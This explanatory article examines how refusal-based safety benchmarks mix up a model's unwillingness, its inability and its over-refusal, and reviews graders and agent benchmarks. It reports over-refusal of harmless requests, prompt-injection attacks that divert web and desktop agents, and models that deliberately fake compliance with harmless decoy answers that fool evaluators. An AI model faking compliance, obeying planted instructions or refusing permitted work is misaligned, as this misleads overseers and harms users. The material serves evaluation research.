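# Refusal-based safety metrics that conflate unwillingness, inability and over-refusal

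## What does a refusal-based safety score measure?

Some people ask large language models for help with fraud, malware, weapons or harassment, and developers train most publicly available models to decline. Researchers test this training with harmful-compliance benchmarks, each of which is a set of harmful requests and a grader that counts how often a model gives harmful help. The result is usually a single percentage.

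Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that most studies of jailbreaking (wording a request so that it gets past a model's safety training) equate safety with refusing harmful requests. But a model can give little harmful help for several reasons, and the percentage can be the same for each. The model may decline harmful requests and answer the rest, try to carry out the harmful ones and fail, or refuse almost anything that sounds risky, including harmless requests.

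### From harmful requests to a percentage

*HarmBench*, a 2024 benchmark whose requests researchers were still reusing in 2026, shows the procedure. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote 510 "behaviors" that most people would not want a public model to exhibit, from cybercrime to copyright violation. To test a model, an attack method first turns each behavior into one or more prompts; the simplest method sends the request unchanged. The model then responds to every prompt. Finally, a grader, usually another language model trained for the job, reads each response and marks it 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not.

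The average of those marks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the grader counts as successfully answered or carried out:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to it, y is the behavior that the prompt is meant to elicit, and c is the grader's mark. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives a safety score, so a rate of 5% becomes "95% safe".

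The score also depends on the number of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison between two attacks in which one was scored on a single response per request and the other on the best of 392. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Everything below assumes one try per request.

### Willingness, ability and over-refusal

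A harmful result requires two things of a model. As Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, put it, a model provides useful harmful information when it is both willing to and capable of doing so. Willingness, in the sense used here, is the probability that a model attempts a request and does not decline it. Ability is the probability that it produces a usable result, given that it attempts the request. Multiply the two:

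P(harmful result | harmful request) = willingness × ability

This follows from the chain rule of probability and the assumption that a model never produces a harmful result without attempting to. It holds even if willingness and ability are not independent. Because the ability term is conditional on the model attempting the request, it covers only the requests that the model attempted. If a model attempts a few easy requests and refuses the hard ones, its measured ability will be high, but the test will have produced no data on how well it could do the hard ones.

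*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, sorts each agent's behavior on harmful tasks into immediate refusal, later refusal, failed attempt and successful completion. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attempted 68.7% of the harmful tasks without refusing and completed 34.7%. Its willingness was therefore about 0.69, and its ability, the share of attempted tasks it completed, was about 0.51. Roughly 65% of the tasks ended without the requested harm, slightly more often because the agent failed (34.0%) than because it refused (31.3%).

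Some benchmarks mostly keep ability out of the score. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success even when the malicious code it produces is wrong, so for most HarmBench requests the ability term drops out and the attack success rate is close to a measure of willingness. Other graders require a working result, so two benchmarks can both report an "attack success rate" but measure different quantities.

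Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model declines:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

Both willingness and ability in the decomposition are probabilities conditional on a *harmful* request. If a benchmark contains only harmful requests, the over-refusal rate could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing the score. A script that replied "I can't help with that" to every input would score 100% on safety. Researchers need separate sets of harmless requests, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, to detect over-refusal.

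In practice, the score also counts some over-refusal as safety, because lists of harmful requests contain mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 prompts of one jailbreak study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable to answer. Refusing the acceptable prompts is over-refusal, but it raises a model's safety score.

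### Three models that score 95%

Suppose a tester sends three models the same 100 harmful requests and, separately, the same 100 harmless ones. The grader counts a harmful request as successful only if the model completes it.

| | Harmful requests attempted | Harmful requests completed | Willingness | Ability | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 95% | 2 |
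| Model B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 95% | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 95% | 60 |

Model A is what most people picture when they hear "95% safe". It refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Model B tries to carry out half of the harmful requests but does so badly. Model C refuses harmful requests as often as Model A, but it also refuses most of the harmless ones.

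Suppose the developer makes each model more capable without changing which requests it refuses. Models A and C still produce 5 harmful results each, because they already completed everything they attempted. If Model B's ability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it completes 25 harmful requests, and at 0.9 it completes 45. Its score then falls from 95% to 55%, even though it refuses the same requests as before.

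Real upgrades usually change refusals too, so the arithmetic is only a guide to where the danger lies. Its direction matches a finding from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks for agents in which a higher score means more harm done. The paper reports that, within a model family, more capable models that do not refuse score higher than less capable ones.

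In deployment with ordinary users, Model C is the outlier instead. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the test results carry over, each of the three models produces about 5 harmful results. Models A and B each refuse 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests, while Model C refuses 5,940.

That last figure is probably too high for everyday traffic, because over-refusal tests deliberately use harmless requests that look dangerous. If a tenth of the harmless requests were of that kind, and the models answered all the others, Model C would refuse 594 and Model A about 20, which is still a thirtyfold gap. An operator facing that many complaints might well loosen Model C's refusals, and its harmful results could then rise above 5.

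Pairs like Model A and Model C exist. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 models with publicly available weights. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of toxic prompts and Llama-3-8B to 0.30%, a difference too small for almost anyone to base a decision on. But Llama refused 11.12% of the benign prompts, nearly fourteen times Qwen's 0.80%.

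Small models behave somewhat like Model B when they work in languages they handle poorly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests together with a web page that would help with them, then audited the answers that a grader had marked as non-harmful. When four small models were told to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the audited answers were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either cited language difficulties or were unusable. A score based on harmfulness alone would count all of these answers as safe.

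### Why the difference matters

People who choose a model by its safety score are assuming that the score predicts how the model will behave in their own use. Model C would be of little use to a hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions about drugs and overdoses. A company that plans to make its model more capable by connecting it to better tools should worry about Model B.

The large developers now publish over-refusal figures next to their harm figures, which deals with the Model C problem fairly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm, and an over-refusal rate on benign prompts from the same policy areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), Claude Sonnet 5 looks marginally safer by harmless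 response rate, at 96.65% against 96.34% for Opus 5, but it also refused 0.59% of the benign prompts, against 0.09% for Opus 5. The two measures therefore rank the models in opposite orders, though both over-refusal rates are so small that many buyers could ignore them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Neither company's headline measure for harmful requests distinguishes a refusal from a failed attempt to comply. A failed answer that helps nobody counts as harmless under Anthropic's definition.

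Researchers also use the score to judge a training method or a defense, by measuring a model before and after the change. A drop from 20 harmful results in 100 to 5 would make the method appear to work, whether it had produced a Model A, a Model B or a Model C. Damaging a model's ability lowers the number of harmful results, as does teaching it to decline.

Defenses for agents show the drift toward Model C. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports results for several defenses on AgentHarm, which pairs each malicious task with a benign rewrite on the same topic. Agents without a defense rarely refused the benign tasks. Every defense substantially raised the refusal rate on them, which the malicious tasks alone would not have shown. The resulting fall in benign performance seems to have come more from those refusals than from outright failures at the tasks.

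Losing ability can also make a model look less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, training them further on narrower tasks. Some of these tasks called for answers of a single letter or word, and some of the resulting models then answered safety benchmark questions the same way. An automated grader marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter cannot help anyone commit a crime. So a training method that badly damages a model's ability may look like a safety improvement under one grader and a safety failure under another, and the change in score after training is hard to interpret unless someone has also checked what the model can still do.

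Researchers also use these scores to test whether safety failures occur together, so that a model prone to one is prone to others. The three failures discussed most below are jailbreak susceptibility, sycophancy and rule violation. Jailbreak susceptibility is how readily a model gives harmful help in response to adversarial prompts. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Rule violation is breaking an instruction set by the developer or operator, for example when a user talks a customer-service model into ignoring its system prompt. If the three occurred together across models, they might share a cause in training, and a test for one could serve as a warning about the others.

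To look for such a pattern, a researcher scores each model on each failure and calculates the correlations. Models A, B and C would all have the same harmful-compliance score, however differently they behave. Suppose that Model B, which is weak, also loses track of the rules in long system prompts. It would then have a good harmful-compliance score and many rule violations, both because it lacks ability. Ability can therefore be a confounder, a variable that influences two measures and so creates or hides a correlation between them. Refusal strictness, meaning how readily a model refuses anything that looks risky, can also be a confounder.

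## How do graders tell a refusal from a failed attempt?

Whether we can learn anything about a model's ability or refusal strictness from a safety score depends on the grader, which may be a simple rule, a classifier, a language model or a person. Plain refusals and complete answers are fairly easy to label, but responses in between are harder. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. The human annotator marked this as a failed attack, which is surely right. But it is hard to tell whether the model was declining indirectly or had misunderstood the request, and many graders have no separate label for either.

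Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. Of these, 39 used safety classifiers, 35 used a language model as judge, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Twenty-three papers did not define harm, so their only criterion for success was the one built into the grader.

### Searching for refusal phrases

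The simplest grader is a list of phrases. A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A full set of harmful instructions containing "is not" would therefore count as a refusal.

The opposite error seems more common. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) describe a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. It instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. Because the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, phrase matching counted it as a successful attack. When Davis and colleagues sorted human-labelled responses by type, phrase matching misclassified every incoherent response, because these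 also lacked refusal phrases.

This grader therefore rates a model as unsafe when a strange prompt makes it incoherent. Model B in the earlier example failed in the same way but was rated safe, because its grader counted only completed requests.

### Moderation filters and trained classifiers

Moderation filters are classifiers that flag toxic or dangerous text. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that this differs from checking whether a response fulfilled a request. A response can be abusive without answering the question, and a useful answer to a harmful question can be polite.

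Both problems appear in the data of Wan and colleagues, where a human annotator found 48 successful attacks among 1,040 responses. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 35 of them, including 23 that answered requests for misinformation, for which the filter has no category. The filter also flagged 45 responses that the annotator counted as failed attacks. Many of these were refusals, flagged for mentioning bombs or weapons because the filter is given the response without the request.

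Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reads both. Its third version missed 3 of the 48 successes and raised 20 false alarms. It may do worse on other material, since Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

Some developers train a classifier specifically for benchmark grading. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the HarmBench classifier from Llama 2 13B. It takes a description of the harmful behavior and the response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behavior. HarmBench counts clear attempts as instances, so the classifier usually labels a failed attempt unsafe. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, it produced only 6 false positives but missed 21 successes.

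### Language models with a rubric

A language model can also grade responses by following written instructions. The best-known rubric of this kind is StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues. The grading model first decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

The grading model gives both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1 before they enter the formula, so a rating of 1 becomes 0, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 5 becomes 1. Here is how four responses to the same harmful request might fare:

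| Response | Refused | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines in one sentence | 1 | any | any | 0 |
| Agrees, but offers nothing specific or believable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives vague general steps | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Gives complete, detailed instructions | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The refusal and the useless attempt both score 0. Keeping the "refused" mark as a separate column would not fully separate them, because under the rubric a response also counts as a refusal if it has no relevant content or gives no specific help. The grading model would probably mark the sauce recipe as a refusal.

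Souly and colleagues had good reason to adopt this rule, because without it a fluent answer to the wrong question could earn high ratings. They wanted to know how much an attacker gains, and for that purpose a refusal and a useless answer are equivalent. But the rule discards the information needed to separate willingness from ability.

Averaging the scores loses more information. Five complete answers among 100 responses give a mean of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.049 from thirteen vague answers like the one in the table.

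#### The 2024 human study

In 2024 Souly and colleagues compared the rubric and seven other graders with human judgment. Five paid annotators rated 1,361 responses from four models, and the researchers treated the median rating of each response as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.484 too high on average. The rubric, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grading model, scored them 0.012 too high, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.161 too low.

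They also ranked jailbreak methods by how well each worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared each grader's ranking with the human one. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation was 0.846 for the rubric, 0.819 for the HarmBench classifier and −0.394 for phrase matching, so the methods that phrase matching rated highly tended to be rated poorly by people. The researchers attribute this to many jailbreaks making a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well, and they backed this explanation with separate experiments on ability.

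The study tested models that are now outdated, but it explains why a near-perfect success rate in an older jailbreak paper deserves suspicion if that rate came from checking responses for refusal phrases.

#### The same rubric with another model

These results depend on both the rubric and the model that applies it. When Davis and colleagues had three small open models grade responses with the StrongREJECT rubric, refusals scored about 0.30 on average. Under the published formula, a refusal can score above 0 only if the grading model fails to recognize it as a refusal.

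Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found that small graders made the opposite mistake. Eight grading models labeled the same responses using a rubric with four labels (refuse, evasive, comply and gibberish). On one set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B never used "comply", while Claude Opus 5 used it for 19.9%. Llama still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78.0% of the responses, because most were obvious refusals. Of the 128 responses that the reference grader marked as compliance, Llama labeled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. The rubric describes evasion partly in terms of fiction, role-play and disclaimers, and the small graders seem to have labeled responses by those features rather than by their harmful content.

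A rubric with four labels has a place for failed attempts, but the line between refusing and evading is still unclear. Suppose someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it. Bin Safi had to decide whether such replies were refusals or evasions. Choosing "evasive" raised the share of non-refusals, as graded by Claude Opus 5, by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other adjustments, it raised that share from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share of responses marked "comply" hardly changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. The estimate of how often the model declined therefore depended heavily on a grading convention, but the estimate of how often it helped did not. Human annotators also found the category hard, and agreed with the reference grader's "evasive" label less than half the time.

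Mu tested six graders against human labels, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, which probably helps with partial answers.

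Mu's other set left out refusals, so the graders had to separate real help from responses that only looked like help. The grader from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, still agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of this set. But only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so labeling every response a failure would have given 78% agreement. More than a third of the responses the grader marked as successful were failures.

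Davis and colleagues show a language model only the response and have it reconstruct the request that the response would answer. They then check whether the reconstruction matches the original request better than several decoys do. This method rarely scores a refusal as help, and its average error on refusals was at most 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale. The error was 0.43 for responses that fulfilled the request and 0.52 for incomplete ones, because the method often could not recover the request from the answer. As a result, it misses a lot of partial help.

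### Grading by outcome

For agents, which act on files, websites or databases, a grader can check whether the harmful task got done. This avoids giving an agent credit for only talking about the task, but it also counts every willing but failed attempt as safe. In SafeArena, a grader that recorded only completion would have grouped the GPT-4o agent's refusals with its failed attempts, which were slightly more common than the refusals.

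Language models have difficulty telling from a log of an agent's actions whether the agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well such judges could distinguish agents that completed an ordinary task from agents that only appeared to. On one of its benchmarks, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success. Checking the database or account directly is probably more reliable where possible.

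*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each text response two ratings from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives information that makes the behavior easier to carry out. A clear refusal gets 0 on both. A cheerful but useless answer would probably get a high rating for legitimization and 0 for enablement, so the two ratings would distinguish it from a refusal. Legitimization is a rough proxy for willingness, since a response can condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it. Fixed rules for each type of hazard then combine the ratings into a single verdict, which by itself doesn't show whether a response was a refusal or a failed attempt.

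### The same responses, different conclusions

Grader errors would matter less if they affected every model equally, because models could still be compared. Wan and colleagues tested this by having eight graders score the same set of responses from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model had responded to the same 520 harmful requests under the same attack. The table shows the human labels and the results from five of the graders. The last one listed is GPT-4o with a prompt that stated what counts as harm and asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

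| Grader | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

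According to the human labels, Llama-2 and Llama-3 were about equally vulnerable, and six of the eight graders scored them within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The moderation filter made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, and that difference was significant.

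Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an equation that helps to explain such reversals:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. When α is small, even a low FPR has a large effect on the measured success rate. Llama Guard caught 94% of the successes and flagged 2% of the failures as successes. With a true rate of 4.6% across both models, the measured success rate is 0.94 × 4.6% + 0.02 × 95.4%, or about 6.2%, and nearly a third of the reported successes were false alarms.

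A ranking can reverse when a grader's error rates differ between models. The moderation filter wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's 494 failed attacks but only 11 of Llama-2's 498. The phrase list classified 32 of those 34 responses as refusals, and none of the 32 contained the harm requested. Most were refusals of requests for bombs or other weapons. Llama-3 got a worse safety score largely because of how it worded its refusals. The HarmBench classifier's gap has a different source. It missed 16 of the 26 real successes against Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news.

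The human labels are also limited, because they come from one person and the rule behind them changes with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response with steps toward the goal counted as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text had to be plausibly harmful, so an obvious joke did not count. The first rule comes close to measuring willingness and the second depends more on the result, so even these reference labels mix the two.

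Nguyen and colleagues found much larger gaps. They tried eight types of attack on three small models with 50 harmful requests each, and graded the results by checking for refusal phrases, by a trained classifier and by Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. Attacks that use translation had a success rate of 96.0% by refusal phrases, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. They ranked first of the eight under refusal phrases and the classifier but last under the rubric.

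When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses neither refused the request nor helped with it, but two of the three graders often counted them as dangerous.

The rubric was not always the strictest grader. For another type of attack, which tends to produce answers written as stories, it reported a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier reported zero. Some of the disagreement may also arise because several attacks produced more than one response per request and the graders selected among them differently. Nobody had checked Qwen3-30B against human labels in this role, so its 2.7% may not be the true figure.

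Changing only the model behind a judge can matter as much as changing the type of grader. Davis and colleagues gave three judge models the same yes-or-no prompt and got success rates from 6% to 88% for one attack. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the judges did not all grade the same responses, and the range overstates how much they disagreed about grading. Still, a published success rate means little unless the judge and its prompt are also reported.

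### Answers that are wrong on purpose

All these graders have trouble with responses that seem to help with a harmful request but that the model has deliberately made useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models that give convincing steps for making a dangerous chemical but list ingredients that do not exist.

The researchers gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a harmless fake. Many models often faked compliance instead of refusing, while others, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, almost never faked. The researchers found no clear pattern. For example, Grok 3 was mostly honest, but the smaller Grok 3 mini and the newer Grok 4 were not.

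They then instructed the models to produce fakes, removed any refusals, and ran eight established graders on the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most harmful, fakes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.975 with the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.994 with the HarmBench classifier. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes. Good fakes score high on the StrongREJECT rubric because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

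A model that deliberately fakes an answer is refusing without saying so, and its wrong answer is not evidence about its ability. A grader that reads only the text will usually count the fake as harmful help, which makes the model look less safe than it is. A grader that tests whether the instructions work will correctly record no harm, but it will count the fake as a failed attempt, so estimates of the model's ability based on those results will be too low.

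To tell a fake answer from an honest mistake, a grader needs information from outside the response. The researchers wrote school mathematics problems in two versions, one with harmless wording and one with harmful wording. If a model told to deceive solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, the error is probably deliberate. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activations, to detect dishonesty. In three models with 32 billion parameters, it flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. The probe worked poorly in the smallest models, and it requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

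The prompts in these experiments either offered faking as an option, with examples, or demanded it. The experiments show that many models can fake and that some will choose to, but they don't measure how often models do so on an ordinary benchmark. The paper cites testers at OpenAI and Anthropic who reported answers that seemed to comply with a jailbreak but were safe, so faking also happens without such prompts. It is unclear how much faking has inflated published attack success rates.

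## When does a weak model pass because it cannot do the harmful task?

How much inability adds to a safety score depends mostly on how much work the harmful request takes. Inability adds little when a model can answer the question in a few paragraphs. Souly and colleagues chose the 313 forbidden questions in StrongREJECT to be simple enough for moderately capable models, and checked that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. They tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. With the best jailbreak for each question, every model averaged at least 0.95 on their 0-to-1 scale. So the models could answer nearly all the questions, and they scored low without a jailbreak because they refused.

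Agents have more ways to fail. To steal a file, an agent may have to find it, open it, copy the contents, go to another site, log in and post them.

### Why long tasks are different

Suppose a harmful task has n steps and the agent completes each with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, an agent that never refuses completes it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent would get a safety score of about 89% without refusing anything.

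| Success rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the agent completes slightly more of the one-step tasks but more than five times as many of the ten-step ones. The formula is crude, because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, and some steps are much harder than others. But it explains why a modest improvement in a model can produce a large change in its safety score.

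A similar pattern appears in tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The user is innocent, so the safe response is to ignore the planted instruction. Willingness here means how often the agent starts to follow it. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 such tests for agents that operate a desktop computer. A script checked whether the harm occurred, and a language model judged whether the agent had attempted it.

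An agent built on GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks overall and completed 66.2%. The gap depended heavily on the type of attack. On a copy of a Reddit-style forum, the agent attempted 95% of the attacks on the integrity of the user's data and completed 90%. These attacks tended to need only a simple action, such as deleting a file. The agent also attempted 88% of the attacks that involved posting private data from the computer online, but completed none. The researchers ran each test three times and counted any success, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the zero.

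### When the jailbreak itself reduces ability

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test their explanation that many jailbreaks make a model less able to answer well. In both, willingness should have stayed constant.

In the first experiment, the researchers sent all 313 forbidden questions, altered by each of the 37 jailbreaks, to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that its developers had trained to stop refusing. Since Dolphin would answer even without a jailbreak, any difference in its scores between jailbreaks should reflect its ability. In the second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, altered by the same jailbreaks. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in the three safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's exam results the most.

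The relationship may be weaker than it looks. The researchers measured refusals by phrase matching, which counts a garbled reply as a non-refusal. A jailbreak that garbles the output would therefore appear both to overcome refusals and to reduce ability. The second experiment also relies on the suspicious text around an exam question never causing GPT-4o to refuse it. The loss of ability isn't inevitable, since two methods that use another language model to rewrite the request got detailed harmful answers fairly often.

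Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduce ability less in stronger models, with average losses ranging from 33.1% in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in Claude Opus 4.6.

### Agents that start an attack and don't finish it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The user asks for something trivial, such as adding a thumbs-up to a post. An attacker, who can write posts and comments but can't change the site itself, has left an instruction to do something worse, such as deleting the user's project. Each agent faced 84 tests, which combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks on each site and two ways of planting the instruction.

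For each test, a language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attack had achieved the attacker's goal. Across the setups, attacks diverted the agents in 17% to 86% of tests and achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. The table gives the main results as counts.

| Model behind the agent | Diverted (of 84) | Attacker's goal achieved (of 84) | Achieved, as a share of diverted |
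|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 43 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42 | 3 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 | 5% |

Counting only achieved goals would make Claude Sonnet 3.7 look about 96% secure, even though the attacker diverted it half of the time. The o1 agent was the easiest to divert and also the most likely to finish the attacker's task. However, the agents used different software and defenses, so the table is not a clean comparison of the models.

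To see why attacks failed, the researchers labeled one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand. In nearly half of cases, its first action served the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, but often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even when its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. The last column therefore probably understates ability a little, because some diverted agents abandoned the attack for the user's task.

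Evtimov and colleagues concluded in *WASP* that the main obstacle for attackers was the agents' limited ability, which they called "security through incompetence" ("security by incompetence" in a later abstract). Even with no attack present, the o1 agent completed only 21% of a set of normal tasks on the same two sites, and the Claude Sonnet 3.5 agent completed 2%.

These models are now old, and even web agents sometimes withstand attacks because they refuse, rather than because they are incompetent. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tested web agents against social engineering and found that explicit refusals accounted for 72.4% of the failed attacks.

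### Do more capable agents do more harm?

If inability keeps the number of harmful results down, more capable agents should produce more of them, other things being equal. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found this pattern in teams of agents that plan trips, write code or manage a user's affairs. One agent in each team had secret orders to get the others to carry out one of 238 harmful actions. The attack succeeded in 67.6% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 81.7% with the 70-billion-parameter one, and in 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1. The researchers also had a language model rate the quality of the teams' plans, articles and code, and found that models with better output tended to be more vulnerable.

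This result may not reflect ability alone, because the traitor ran on the same model as its teammates. A stronger model may be better both at carrying out harmful actions and at persuading others to do so. A separate test had no persuasive traitor, and the attacker instead added a fixed instruction to the user's request. The larger Llama model was still more vulnerable, at 64.1% against 52.0%, so the traitor's skill can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3, a reasoning model, is an exception to the trend, with the lowest rate of the eight models in the main test, 40.1%.

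*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen et al., 2025) compared 13 models on 245 tasks that used external tools, with one attack built into each task. The share of user tasks a model completed correlated negatively with the share of attacks that failed against it (−0.572, p = 0.041), so models that were better at the work tended to be less secure. For example, attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time against o4-mini, which completed 21.2% of tasks, and 29.8% of the time against Qwen3-235B, which completed 10.2%.

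The result is fragile because it rests on only 13 models. Without Qwen3-235B, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is about −0.49 and no longer statistically significant. In the result's favor, nearly half of the attacks were designed to make the user's task fail, which should have made vulnerable models look less capable, but the correlation was in the opposite direction.

Zong and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because developers have trained the better models to follow instructions precisely, and these models then follow malicious instructions too. That would be a difference in willingness, not ability. The benchmark records whether an attack succeeded but not whether the agent tried and failed, so we can't tell from its results whether willingness or ability explains the pattern.

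*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) comes much closer to isolating ability. Sun and Zhang gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm and 36 tasks that could end in harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as drawing a hateful symbol. Others involved planted instructions, or innocent requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. Human annotators labeled each run as a successful attack, a refusal or a failed attempt.

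No model refused, so every run without harm was a failed attempt, and each model's safety score came entirely from inability. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate rose with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The rate was 72.22% at low effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high, so the same model's safety score fell from about 28% to about 6%.

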